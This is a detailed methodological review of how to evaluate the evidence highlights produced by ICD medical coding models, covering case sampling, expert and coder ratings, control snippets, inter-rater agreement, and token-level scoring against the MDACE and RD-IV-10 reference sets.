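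Three frequency bands, two name groups and three outcomes make 18 strata. Twenty cases from each would be 360 highlights, and a stratum with no failures would have an upper bound of 14% on its failure rate. If that is too much work, merging the two lower frequency bands is better than dropping the wrong predictions, and it leaves 12 strata and 240 highlights. Some strata will have fewer than 20 cases, especially correct predictions of rare codes. The study should use every case in those strata and report how many there were.

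Highlights for missed codes need separate treatment. If the highest weights are on the right words, the model gave weight to the evidence but still didn't assign the code. Coders wouldn't see these highlights in practice, so they shouldn't count towards a figure for how useful the highlights are.

No note should supply more than one case. Highlights from the same note share its writing style, abbreviations and errors, so three successes from one note are weaker evidence than three from different patients. The study should also report how many different codes each stratum includes, because 20 cases from the stratum with the most frequent codes could be mostly hypertension.

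Drawing equal numbers from groups of different sizes distorts the overall average unless the results are weighted by group size. Suppose the code's name appears in the note for 90% of a model's correct predictions, and 95% of the highlights are good when the name is present, compared with 40% when it is absent. A study that samples both groups equally and averages the results would report 67.5%, but the share of good highlights among all correct predictions is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40%, or 89.5%. The paper should report both group results next to the weighted figure, because readers who saw only the 89.5% would not know that the highlights usually fail when the name is absent.

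*CoLa-ICD* (2026) shows why rare codes are worth reporting separately. For each code, it removes the span with the highest attention weight and records how far the predicted probability falls. The average drop was 0.097 over all codes and 0.113 for rare ones, compared with 0.037 when a random span was removed for a rare code. On this measure, the model's highlights were no worse for rare codes than for the rest, which a figure with three examples could not have shown. This is unexpected because most models predict rare codes poorly.

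Researchers should draw the cases at random before anyone has looked at the highlights, and record the random seed so that others can repeat the draw. Those who still want a figure can print the first four cases on the random list, whatever they look like. Replacing an unflattering case with the fifth would be hand-picking again.

### What case studies are good for

A single example can show that something happens, but not how often. Liu and colleagues' last example is a code for tube feeding that HiLAT predicted correctly, although the highlighted text has nothing to do with feeding. This case is enough to show that a correct code doesn't guarantee a meaningful highlight.

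Individual cases are also the best source of hypotheses. The ventilation example suggests that HiLAT doesn't work out durations from the text. To test this, a researcher could collect all the notes in which a patient was on a ventilator for more than 96 hours and count how often the model chooses the code for a shorter duration. The sepsis example suggests a similar count for notes in which "possible" or "suspected" comes before a diagnosis. In both tests, the hypothesis determines which notes qualify, and the researcher has to include all of them or a random sample.

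A search for failures doesn't have to use random cases, and it shouldn't when the failures are rare. If 10% of highlights fail in some way, 20 random cases have an 88% chance of including at least one failure. If only 1% fail, the chance drops to 18%, and it makes more sense to check notes where failures seem likely, such as those with negations, long medication lists or several similar diagnoses. The paper should list failures found this way separately from the random sample and exclude them from the sample's failure rate.

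## Having physicians and coders rate the highlighted text

After selecting the cases, researchers need qualified people to judge the highlights. Two studies of coding models have done this in some detail, one with a single physician and one with professional coders. Their results look very different, partly because the studies used different kinds of raters and asked them different questions.

### One physician, 100 codes

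Mullenbach and colleagues randomly sampled 100 predicted codes from the MIMIC-III test set. For each code, a physician read the code's description and four snippets from the discharge summary. He didn't know which method had picked which snippet, and all the snippets had the same format.

The four methods were:

- **CAML**, which picked the words with the most attention.
- **A convolutional network without attention (CNN)**, from which the researchers took the words that added most to its score for the code.
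- **Logistic regression**, a simple model in which every word has a fixed weight for each code. The snippet was the four-word sequence with the highest total.
- **Description matching**, which used no coding model at all. A program compared every four-word sequence in the note with the code's official description, gave rare words more weight, and picked the closest match.

The physician selected every snippet that he felt adequately explained the code. He could also mark a snippet as "highly informative" if it was particularly informative compared with the others. The paper gives only the counts, so the 95% intervals below are calculated from those counts and the sample size.

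| Method | Informative (of 100) | 95% interval | Highly informative (of 100) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAML | 46 | 37–56 | 22 | 15–31 |
| Description matching | 48 | 38–58 | 20 | 13–29 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 32–51 | 18 | 12–27 |
| CNN | 36 | 27–46 | 13 | 8–21 |

The paper doesn't make clear whether the 46 "informative" snippets include the 22 "highly informative" ones, but they probably do. Wood-Doughty and colleagues obtained the physician's original marks and report that 42% of snippets had either mark. The four "informative" counts add up to 171 of 400 snippets, or 43%, whereas adding the "highly informative" counts would give 61%. If the 46 do include the 22, the physician gave neither mark to 54 of CAML's 100 snippets, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that attention finds meaningful explanations for each code.

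The most important result is that the physician rated snippets from description matching as highly as those from CAML's attention. Description matching doesn't use the coding model, so it would pick the same snippet however well or badly the model worked. A good rating therefore shows that the note contains suitable text and that the method found it, but it can't show, by itself, what the model did.

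The ratings were also a poor guide to how well a model codes. Logistic regression had a micro-F1 of 27% on the full set of codes, compared with 54% for CAML, but its snippets were rated only five points lower.

The study gave description matching an advantage, as the paper acknowledges, by removing cases in which no sequence in the note had any similarity to the code's description. These cases make up about 12% of the note-code pairs in the test set, and counting them as failures would lower the method's rate from 48% to about 42%. Nobody knows how CAML would have done on them. Attention could have been most useful in these cases, because searching the note for the description finds nothing.

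Description matching makes crude mistakes. For systolic heart failure, it picked a snippet reporting that the "pulmonary artery systolic pressure is normal", which the physician rejected. He also rejected CAML's snippet, which described a leaking mitral valve. The snippet he marked as highly informative came from logistic regression and mentioned "systolic dysfunction".

Another physician might have chosen differently, and a study with one rater can't measure how often that would happen. Mullenbach and colleagues wrote "More experts needed!" on the results slide of a talk about the paper.

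### Lay raters and professional coders

Kim and colleagues collected far more ratings. They took 3,813 codes that both versions of xRAC had predicted on the MIMIC-III test set and listed each with two snippets, one from attention and one from the imitating linear models (distillation). The sheet omitted the methods' names, and the order of the snippets varied.

Two annotators without coding experience worked on the sheet full-time for two weeks. Six certified coders worked on it part-time for three weeks.

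| Raters | Snippets from | Highly informative | Informative | Irrelevant | Accepted (first two combined) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay annotators | Attention | 1,652 | 1,389 | 772 | 79.75% |
| Lay annotators | Distillation | 865 | 1,318 | 1,630 | 57.25% |
| Coders | Attention | 1,283 | 1,094 | 1,436 | 62.34% |
| Coders | Distillation | 145 | 212 | 3,456 | 9.36% |

The lay annotators and the coders both preferred the attention snippets, but the lay annotators accepted at least 1,826 distillation snippets that the coders rejected, or 48% of all distillation snippets. A study with only lay raters would have reported that distillation gives acceptable explanations more than half the time.

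Kim and colleagues compared the groups snippet by snippet using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of snippets both groups put in a category divided by the number at least one group put there. The last column below shows roughly the similarity to expect if both groups had assigned the same numbers of ratings at random.

| Snippets and category | Jaccard similarity | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
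| Attention, highly informative | 39.2% | 23% |
| Attention, informative | 18.5% | 19% |
| Distillation, highly informative | 7.0% | 3% |
| Distillation, informative | 5.0% | 5% |

The groups agreed more than chance would predict on which snippets were highly informative, but no more than chance on which were informative. The definition of this middle category may explain the difference. A snippet counted as informative if it adequately explained the code, or if it was related to the code's description or close to it in meaning. A strict rater could therefore require an adequate explanation while a generous rater accepted a related snippet, and both would be following the instructions.

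Kim and colleagues conclude that snippets can't replace a coder's expertise, and the figures support this. The 62.34% result needs more caution, though sampling error isn't the main reason. With 3,813 codes, the margin of error from sampling is only about 1.5 percentage points.

All the annotators were internal, and the lead researcher worked at AKASA, a company that develops coding software. Managers monitored consistency within each group, but the paper doesn't report a figure for it. The published counts contain one verdict per snippet from each group, so readers can't tell how often two coders would have disagreed. Restricting the sample to codes that both versions predicted probably made the sample easier, because the linear models can only use individual words. The study also didn't compare the highlighted text with description matching or random snippets, so readers can't know whether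 a text search would have reached 62% too.

The scores of 62% for xRAC's attention and 46% for CAML's don't show that xRAC's is better, because the raters, codes and definitions of "informative" all differed. Li and colleagues note more generally that physicians have used various rubrics to assess these explanations.

### Replacing the physician with a classifier

Expert ratings are expensive, which makes predicting them an attractive alternative. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2022) wanted to compare the distillation method in *Model Distillation for Faithful Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* with CAML's method. They had the physician's marks from the CAML study, but the records of which method had produced which snippet were missing. They also couldn't add their own snippets to the old ratings, because the physician had judged the original four snippets side by side.

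They first rebuilt the missing records by retraining or reimplementing the methods and checking which rated snippets each one ranked highest. This gave CAML 54 acceptances instead of the published 46, and the CNN 46 instead of 36. These changes are larger than most differences between methods in the original study.

The researchers then trained a classifier on the marks for 99 of the 100 codes. It turns the snippet and the code's description into 200 numbers each and uses these to predict whether the physician would have accepted the snippet. The classifier was right 67.2% of the time when they held out one snippet at a time, and 60.6% of the time when they held out all four snippets for a code. Always answering "no" would be right about 55% of the time.

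Some of the published scores show that this is a weak substitute. The classifier counted snippets scoring above 0.45 as informative.

| Code | Part of the snippet | Physician's verdict | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign body in main bronchus | "showing large mucus plug on the left" | Highly informative | 0.38 |
| Systolic heart failure | "systolic dysfunction with ef of seen" | Highly informative | 0.39 |
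| Aneurysm of other visceral artery | "right hepatic artery branch pseudoaneurysm" | Informative | 0.55 |
| Aneurysm of other visceral artery | "colonic fistula r colectomy partial l nephrectomy" | None | 0.57 |
| Calculus of kidney (kidney stone) | "irritable bowel syndrome gastroparesis osteoporosis anxiety" | None | 0.46 |

The bowel and kidney operations scored higher than the aneurysm itself. In these examples, the score seems to depend more on the code than on the snippet. All four snippets that the classifier scored for the aneurysm code got between 0.55 and 0.57, and all four for heart failure got between 0.36 and 0.39.

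In the 2021 version of their work, Wood-Doughty and colleagues reported that their method scored 65 out of 99, significantly better than the 48 for DR-CAML, a variant of CAML. In the 2022 version, the scores were 52 and 48. After accounting for the classifier's uncertainty, they called the methods "essentially indistinguishable", which is the sounder conclusion.

The approach assumes that one physician's judgment is the right standard, that about 400 marks are enough to learn it, and that the classifier will also work on snippets from new methods. A hospital could use such a classifier to decide which highlights people should read first, but a study shouldn't report the classifier's output as physician ratings. It also shouldn't report a language model's ratings that way unless it has first compared them with people's ratings of the same cases.

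### Physician or coder?

A physician can judge whether the patient has the condition, while a coder can judge whether the documentation justifies the code. These judgements often differ, so researchers have to decide which one they need before recruiting raters.

*Dynamically Extracting Outcome-Specific Problem Lists from Clinical Notes with Guided Multi-Headed Attention* (2020) reports an expert review of a model's 50 most confident "false positives". In 37 of them, the patient did have the condition. The reviewers deliberately didn't hold themselves to ICD coding standards, so the result doesn't mean that a coder should have assigned those 37 codes.

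Physicians also accept indirect evidence that coders can't use. In *This Patient Looks Like That Patient* (2022), two doctors rated the highlights of ProtoPatient, a model that uses label-wise attention to predict diagnoses from admission notes. They found it plausible that the model highlighted obesity as evidence of type 2 diabetes, and a history of taking the anticoagulant Coumadin as evidence of atrial fibrillation. These are good highlights for a model that predicts risks, but a coder who assigned diabetes because a patient was obese would be making a serious error.

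The mucus plug in the CAML study is harder to judge. A physician can easily see a plug in the airway as something that shouldn't be there, and the physician in the study rated the snippet highly informative for "foreign body in main bronchus". A coder would have to check whether the index allows that code for mucus.

The opposite problem is a correct clinical idea with the wrong code. Expert reviewers in *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) found that the model's predictions often captured the correct clinical intent even when the code wasn't exactly right. Physicians may be lenient about such errors, but an insurer won't overlook them.

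*The Anatomy of Evidence* points out that coding rules differ by country, so for billing or auditing, the raters should be certified coders who know the local rules. For research that uses codes to find patients with a disease, physicians are the better choice. A study that uses both should ask physicians whether the patient probably has the disease and coders whether the rules allow the code. It should report the answers separately, because averaging them would mix two different judgments.

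### The wording of the question and the scale

"Do the words in bold justify this code under the current guidelines, rather than a neighbouring code?" is a better question for coders than "Is this highlight informative?", which is too vague because a word can be informative about a disease without justifying a code. Zhang and colleagues use a similar standard when they check evidence for training their model. The text must support the details that separate a code from its neighbours, such as the body part, the side, the cause and whether the condition is acute. Under this standard, "heart failure" alone would not justify I50.23, acute on chronic systolic heart failure. The question about the surrounding passage should be separate.

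Raters can give the opposite verdict when asked to imagine a slightly different situation. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), medical experts rated machine-generated explanations as plausible, especially those that pointed to findings in favour of the diagnosis. But most of them said they wouldn't use such explanations to justify a decision to a colleague, which plausibility ratings alone would not have shown.

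A rating scale is more useful when each point is tied to something the rater would do. *MKE-Coder* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of a coding system for Chinese hospital records, uses a three-level scale of this kind. The system retrieves sentences as evidence rather than using attention highlights, but the scale would work for either.

| Rating | What the coder does next |
|---|---|
| Fully supported | Accepts the code without reviewing the whole record |
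| Partially supported | Checks only the parts of the code that lack evidence |
| Unable to support | Goes back to the full record or other sources |

Coders with two to five years of experience rated nearly half of the evidence sets as fully supporting the code and only 3.84% as unable to support it. A coder who reads only the highlighted text may miss a later entry that rules out the diagnosis, so the top rating should mean "I would need no further evidence *for* this code".

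Ratings should also be absolute, with each snippet judged on its own. In the CAML study, whether a snippet was rated "highly informative" depended on which other snippets were on the page, so a strong competing method could have lowered CAML's score of 22 without any change to CAML. Absolute ratings also let later researchers add a method, if they can recruit comparable raters and have a record of where every snippet came from.

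### What the raters shouldn't know

At a minimum, raters shouldn't know which method produced each set of highlights. They also shouldn't see the model's predicted probability or know whether the hospital assigned the code, because either could sway a borderline verdict. Highlights from every method should have the same format. If attention highlights appear as scattered words and the controls as phrases, raters will soon learn to tell them apart. People who built the model shouldn't rate it.

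The rating can have two stages. The rater first judges the highlight and records a verdict that can't be changed later. The rater then opens the full note and decides whether the code is correct. The dangerous cases are those in which the rater approves the highlight but then finds that the code is wrong.

Blinding can also fail because raters remember earlier versions of a case. A rater who has just seen "acute on chronic systolic heart failure" in one version may read it into the next, which shows only "heart". In a study by You and colleagues, coders coded the same records with and without assistance, three weeks apart. If a gap that long is impractical, the versions of a case should at least be in separate sessions and in random order.

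### Control snippets

Control highlights provide a baseline for interpreting the acceptance rate. Raters should see them mixed in with the real highlights, without knowing which cases contain them.

The raters also judge **random snippets** from the same note, each the same length as the highlight, to show how readily they say yes. Some of these snippets will get a yes, because a note about heart failure mentions the condition in many places.

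Description matching shows how well a text search performs without the model. Cases without a match should stay in the sample and count as failures.

**Pairing a real highlight with the wrong code** tests whether raters read critically and whether the highlight is specific to its code. The wrong code should usually be closely related to the correct one. For example, the highlight for I50.23 could appear with I50.33, acute on chronic *diastolic* heart failure. If raters accept "heart failure" as support for both codes, the highlight doesn't distinguish between them.

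Suppose that a review produced these invented results:

| What the raters saw | Accepted |
|---|---|
| The model's highlight with the model's code | 70% |
| Description matching with the model's code | 66% |
| A random snippet with the model's code | 15% |
| The model's highlight with a neighbouring code | 40% |

A paper could truthfully report that experts accepted 70% of the highlights, compared with 15% of random text. But a search for the code's name does nearly as well as the model, and the experts accepted 40% of the highlights for a deliberately wrong code. That 40% is worrying for anyone planning to use the highlights to catch coding errors.

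In the ProtoPatient study, doctors rated highlights for both correct and wrong predictions, which provides a natural version of the wrong-code control. They judged the highlighted words to be mostly relevant for 78 of 88 correct predictions (89%), but also for 50 of 71 wrong ones (70%). Of all 159 predicted diagnoses, 55% were correct, compared with 61% of those with mostly relevant highlights, so a convincing highlight was only a slight reason to trust the prediction. The model predicts risks from admission notes, so some of its wrong predictions may have been reasonable at the time, and a coding model might do better.

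Controls add a manageable amount of work. The lay annotators in the xRAC study rated 7,626 snippets in two weeks, or about 75 seconds per snippet if they divided the snippets between them and worked 40 hours a week. At that speed, one rater would need 20 hours to rate 240 highlights with three controls each. If that is too much, researchers can include controls for only a random half of the cases.

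### Measuring agreement between raters

At least two people should rate every case independently, before any discussion. The simplest measure of their agreement is the percentage of cases in which they gave the same verdict, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both raters had assigned their ratings at random in the same proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

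In an invented example, two coders rate 50 highlights:

| | Coder B accepts | Coder B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A accepts** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **Coder A rejects** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total** | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The two coders agree on 35 of 50 cases, so $p_o$ is 0.70. Coder A accepts 60% of the highlights and coder B accepts 50%. By chance, both would accept 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the cases and both would reject 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so $p_e$ is 0.50. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.40. The coders share some standard but apply it too differently for a single coder's verdicts to be reliable.

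The counts and Jaccard similarity published in the xRAC study imply a kappa of about 0.30 for agreement between lay annotators and coders on whether an attention snippet was highly informative.

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most cases, if one answer is much more common than the other. This happened in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), where experts answered questions about cancer patients' records. On one set of 40 questions, they agreed 75.0% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34 because 72.5% of the answers were "False". On another set of 32 questions, agreement was slightly higher at 81.2%, and kappa was 0.74.

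Reviews of highlights are prone to the same problem. If two coders each accept 90% of a good model's highlights, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, and a few disagreements would be enough to lower kappa. Papers should therefore report the full table of verdicts alongside kappa. Including the controls would usually raise kappa, because they add cases that both raters reject, so papers should report kappa for the real highlights separately.

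After rating independently, the coders can discuss their disagreements and record the reason for each one. In the myeloma study's main group of patients, 39.2% of the disagreements that went to adjudication were equivalent answers, and only 8.4% were clinically significant. For highlights, it is useful to distinguish disagreements where one coder overlooked a word from those where two coders interpret a guideline differently. Discussion can settle the first kind, but the second may mean that the guideline is unclear, and forcing a consensus would hide that.

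### Comparing two methods on the same cases

When the same raters judge two methods on the same cases, only the cases in which one method succeeds and the other fails help show which method is better. McNemar's test uses these cases to calculate how likely a split at least this uneven would be if each method had an equal chance of being the one that succeeded.

The CAML study can't settle whether attention beats the CNN, because the paper gives only the totals, 46 and 36. Two invented overlaps, both consistent with these totals, lead to different conclusions:

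| Both accepted | Only CAML accepted | Only CNN accepted | Neither accepted | Probability of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 12 | 2 | 52 | 1.3% |
| 20 | 26 | 16 | 38 | 16% |

CAML leads by ten points in both rows. In the first, it wins 12 of the 14 cases where the methods' verdicts differ, which would rarely happen by chance. In the second, it wins 26 of 42, which isn't convincing. A paper should therefore publish all four counts, or preferably the verdict for every case.

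The same calculation helps choose the number of cases. Suppose attention succeeds where description matching fails in 15% of cases, and the reverse happens in 5%. A study would need roughly 155 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the true difference is smaller, as the CAML results suggest it may be, the study would need many more.

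## Scoring highlights against evidence marked by people

An expert review covers only the highlights that the experts saw. If a hospital retrains its model or changes the highlighting rule, the experts have to repeat the review. For repeated use, it takes less work to have people mark the evidence for each code once, without seeing any highlights. A program can then compare any number of models' highlights with this reference.

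However, the program counts a highlighted word as a mistake whenever the annotators didn't mark it, even if it is a good alternative to the words they did mark. The scores therefore depend heavily on how the annotators worked.

### Two public reference sets

For MDACE, Cheng and colleagues hired two teams of two professional coders. One team coded 302 MIMIC-III charts for hospital billing, and the other coded 52 of the same charts for physicians' billing. Both teams used ICD-10, and a program translated their diagnosis codes into ICD-9 for use with older models.

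The hospital-billing coders used sufficient annotation, meaning that once they felt comfortable with a code, they marked the text that supported it and moved on. The physician-billing coders used complete annotation, which aims to mark all the evidence. This took so much longer that they finished only 52 charts.

Li and colleagues built the second set, RD-IV-10, from 150 discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV. An annotator with a bachelor's degree in medicine received each summary with the hospital's list of codes and highlighted all the text that supported each code. As a check, a second annotator with a master's degree in medicine marked the evidence for some of the codes in 13 summaries. Li and colleagues don't describe either annotator as a professional coder.

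| | MDACE, hospital billing | MDACE, physicians' billing | RD-IV-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts or summaries | 302 | 52 | 150 |
| Annotators | Professional coders | Professional coders | People with medical degrees |
| Annotation | Sufficient | Complete | All supporting text |
| Codes per chart | 11.3 | 31.4 | 14.8 |
| Evidence spans per chart | 13.0 | 107.0 | 35.9 |
| Tokens per span | 2.2 | 2.0 | 5.4 |

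The hospital-billing coders marked about 2.5 tokens per code, while RD-IV-10 has about 13. A three-word highlight could therefore match the coders' evidence perfectly but miss most of the evidence in RD-IV-10.

The sufficient evidence in MDACE is not simply a part of the complete evidence. *The Anatomy of Evidence* found that the hospital-billing evidence was a strict subset of the physician-billing evidence in only 55 of the 331 cases where both teams had assigned the same code to the same note. This count may leave out cases where both teams marked exactly the same words, but it is still low. The paper also warns against training on one team's charts and testing on the other's, because the same patients appear in both.

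Both references contain mistakes. Cheng and colleagues found that coders sometimes left out modifiers, marking "effusions" where the evidence was "bilateral pleural effusions". Their annotation tool also couldn't link two separate pieces of text as evidence for one code. *The Anatomy of Evidence* describes a chart in which a coder marked only "in the distant past" as evidence of past smoking, although "smoked" came earlier in the sentence. A model that highlighted "smoked" would score zero for that code.

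Some of the evidence in RD-IV-10 is medically related to its code but doesn't justify it. For example, Z79.01 is the code for long-term use of anticoagulants, such as warfarin. Li and colleagues list aspirin and Plavix (clopidogrel) as evidence for it, but these are antiplatelet drugs, which reduce clotting by a different mechanism. ICD-10-CM has a separate code, Z79.02, for antithrombotics and antiplatelets, and the paper's annotated evidence for that code also includes both drugs. A model that correctly ignored Plavix when assigning Z79.01 would lose points. Anyone using the set for medication codes should first check these entries, especially aspirin, against the current code book.

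The annotators of RD-IV-10 found no evidence for 199 (8%) of the 2,422 codes on the hospital's lists. Past smoking is the most common of these. Li and colleagues mostly blame errors by the original coders. Another possible explanation is that those coders had more notes to work from, as Zhang and colleagues found.

### How well the annotators agree

Before the main work on MDACE began, both coders in each team marked the same three charts independently. Cheng and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, as kappa does, and also allows several codes for one piece of text:

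$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and Cheng and colleagues treat values above 0.80 as strong.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital billing | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Physicians' billing | 0.24 | 0.96 |

Much of the initial disagreement was harmless. For cardiac arrest (I46.9), one coder marked "Asystole" in the discharge summary, and the other marked "cardiac arrest" in a consultation note. Both were right, but the marked passages had no words in common. Coders also differed on whether to include symptoms and external causes, which aren't essential for billing. In the physician-billing team, one coder's inexperience lowered agreement.

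The figures before discussion are a better guide to what a model can achieve than the figures after it, because a model is in the position of a third coder working alone. The later figures show that the coders could settle their differences, with a supervisor deciding any that remained, but not that a third coder would mark the same text.

Li and colleagues report agreement on RD-IV-10 as an F1 score, which they also use to score models. Agreement was 53% for individual tokens and 32% for whole spans.

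The span figure exaggerates the disagreement. In the published examples, "MRSA UTI" (a urinary tract infection with a resistant bacterium) counts as a mismatch because one annotator included the space after it. "Right-sided rib fractures" and "rib fractures" also count as a mismatch, which is more justified because the side can affect the code.

The two annotators marked very different amounts of text, which the token figure does not show. About 80% of the first annotator's tokens were also in the second's selection, but only 44% of the second's were in the first's, so the second annotator marked nearly twice as much text. Since the first annotator marked all 150 summaries, the reference probably leaves out a good deal of text that another medically trained person would have included.

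A model as good as the second annotator would score about 53% against the first. A score of 50% on RD-IV-10 could therefore be close to human performance, although readers used to other benchmarks might think it poor. A model trained on the first annotator's work could score above 53% by learning that person's habits. The 53% figure is also rough, because it comes from only 13 summaries.

### Counting the matches

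Three numbers describe the overlap between a highlight and the marked evidence. Precision is the share of highlighted tokens that the annotators also marked. Recall is the share of marked tokens that the model highlighted. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Span scores use the same formulas but count whole spans, and a span is correct only if it matches exactly. Position-independent scores compare only the words, regardless of where they appear in the note.

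One of Cheng and colleagues' examples shows how much these choices matter. For code 584.9, acute kidney failure, the coder marked "Acute Renal Failure". One version of their model, trained only on codes, highlighted "Renal", "creatinine" and "renal". The other, trained on marked evidence as well, highlighted "Acute Renal Failure" and "renal failure". The scores below assume that the capitalised words are the ones the coder marked. The position-independent score counts each distinct word once and ignores capital letters.

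| | Trained on codes only | Also trained on marked evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Token precision | 1 of 3 (33%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Token recall | 1 of 3 (33%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Token F1 | 33% | 75% |
| Span F1 | 0% | 67% |
| Position-independent token F1 | 40% | 100% |

The second highlight contains everything the coder marked, plus another mention of the same condition. A coder would hardly object to the extra mention, but it lowers token F1 by 25 points.

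Published studies usually pool the tokens from all codes and notes before calculating precision and recall, so a code with forty marked tokens counts twenty times as much as a code with two.

### The right words in the wrong place

Sufficient annotation makes this problem worse. Suppose a note mentions hypertension four times and the coder marks only the first mention. A model that highlights only the second mention scores zero. One that highlights all four has a precision of 25%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 40%. Neither model's highlights are medically wrong, and both would score 100% if the program ignored position.

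MDACE can help estimate how much this matters, because one team of coders stopped at sufficient evidence while the other tried to mark every mention. Cheng and colleagues tested the same type of model on both sets of charts. On the hospital-billing charts, where the coders stopped at sufficient evidence, the model's token precision was 37.4% when position counted and 69.4% when it didn't. On the physicians' billing charts, it rose only from 32.6% to 41.0%. Other factors may explain part of this difference, since the two sets also differ in their codes and types of notes, and the model read only the first 5,000 tokens of each chart. Still, the results suggest that many of the apparent mistakes on the hospital-billing charts were correct words that the coders hadn't marked again.

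Ignoring position can count wrong highlights as correct. If a coder marked "diabetes" as evidence for a patient's diabetes, a highlight on the same word in "mother has diabetes" would also count. It is best to report scores both with and without position, because the first is usually too strict and the second too lenient. A large gap between them is a reason to read some of the highlights.

### What the studies found

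The main results look contradictory. All the MDACE results below come from hospital-billing discharge summaries.

| Study | Highlights | Reference | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | CAML, attention | MDACE | Token F1 | 21.4% |
| | EffectiveCAN, attention | MDACE | Token F1 | 36.2% |
| | EffectiveCAN trained on marked evidence, attention | MDACE | Token F1 | 43.0% |
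| Edin and colleagues | PLM-ICD, attention | MDACE | Token F1 | 36.6% |
| | PLM-ICD trained on marked evidence, attention | MDACE | Token F1 | 42.2% |
| | PLM-ICD, AttInGrad | MDACE | Token F1 | 41.5% |
| *The Anatomy of Evidence* | PLM-ICD trained on marked evidence, AttInGrad | MDACE | At least one correct token | About 80% |
| Li and colleagues | CAML, attention | RD-IV-10 | Position-independent token F1 | 6.5% |
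| | LAAT, attention | RD-IV-10 | Position-independent token F1 | 7.2% |
| | PLM-ICD, attention | RD-IV-10 | Position-independent token F1 | 8.8% |
| | Gemini 2 Flash, quotations from the note | RD-IV-10 | Position-independent token F1 | 37.3% |

EffectiveCAN is a convolutional model with label-wise attention, like CAML but with more layers. AttInGrad is Edin and colleagues' refinement of attention.

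The scores for attention vary a lot between training runs. Cheng and colleagues trained CAML three times, and one run gave much better highlights than the other two. The standard deviation was 12 points, more than half the average score. Edin and colleagues trained each version of PLM-ICD ten times, and the standard deviation for ordinary attention was 5.3 points. A difference of five points between two single runs may therefore be due to chance. The test set is also small, with 61 discharge summaries.

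The 80% comes from a more generous measure. *The Anatomy of Evidence* sorted the results for 586 evidence spans into five groups:

- **Exact match:** the model highlighted exactly the marked tokens.
- **Proximate match:** it highlighted at least one token of every marked passage, and any extra tokens were within ten tokens of the marked text.
- **Partial match:** there was some overlap, but the model missed a marked passage entirely or highlighted something further away.
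- **No match:** the model highlighted only unmarked tokens.
- **Empty:** it highlighted nothing.

The first three groups make up the 80%. The paper argues that guiding a coder's attention to the right part of the note is often enough, and a single correct token can do that. Highlighting "failure" in "acute renal failure" would take the coder to the right line, though it wouldn't justify the code.

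The model is one of ten that Edin and colleagues trained on marked evidence. Those ten averaged a token F1 of 43.0% with AttInGrad. *The Anatomy of Evidence* uses the one with the best highlights, so that model should score somewhat above the average, but most of the gap between 43% and 80% comes from the change of measure.

Two of the paper's authors, who have basic medical knowledge, then read the highlights in the "no match" group. About half had the same wording as the marked evidence or a close variant, such as "obese" for "obesity" (46% for this model and 53% for one trained without marked evidence). If these count as successes, the 80% rises to nearly 90%. But the authors compared only the words, not the context, so a negated mention or a relative's illness could have been counted as a match. They recommend expert assessment for a more precise analysis.

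### Why PLM-ICD scores 37% in one study and 9% in another

Edin and colleagues slightly modified PLM-ICD's attention layer, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference in scores. The length of the highlights matters much more. Edin and colleagues used a tuned threshold that kept the highlights short, whereas Li and colleagues selected a fixed amount of text far longer than the evidence.

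If annotators marked $k$ tokens for a code and the model highlights a larger number $n$, even a perfect highlight that includes all $k$ can't score above

$$F_{\max} = \frac{2k}{n+k}.$$

For the average RD-IV-10 code, with 13 marked tokens, the limits are:

| Highlighted tokens | Highest possible F1 |
|---|---|
| 13 | 100% |
| 20 | 79% |
| 50 | 41% |
| 100 | 23% |
| 200 | 12% |

Li and colleagues report a highlight length of 200 tokens in their main results. This limit applies to each code, not to each summary. The comparison covers 64 summaries, so a limit of 200 tokens per summary would allow at most 12,800 in total, but the detailed results list 194,791 highlighted tokens for CAML. That is about 3,000 per summary, or 200 for each of about 15 codes.

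The detailed results also show that the published scores of 6.5% to 8.8% come from a different setting, in which the model highlights the top 10% of tokens for each code. With 200 tokens, the scores are slightly lower, between 5.9% and 8.5%. The highest possible F1 is similar in both settings. It is about 14% for 169 tokens, which is a tenth of an average summary.

Gemini's highlights were much shorter, so its limit was much higher. Comparing recall shows how much of the gap in F1 is due to length:

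| | Distinct tokens highlighted | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD, top 10% | 120,777 | 4.8% | 56.4% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 18,935 | 26.7% | 61.9% | 37.3% |

PLM-ICD's attention found nearly as much of the marked evidence as Gemini did, but it highlighted over six times as many tokens. The token counts aren't exactly comparable, because PLM-ICD splits some words into pieces. Gemini's output is clearly better for a coder, since it contains far less irrelevant text. In a separate test on the 50 most frequent codes, PLM-ICD scored 12.0% with 50 tokens and 6.0% with 200, while Gemini scored 31.4%. Li and colleagues didn't report results for highlights as short as the evidence, so the results don't show how attention would do with 13 or 20 tokens per code.

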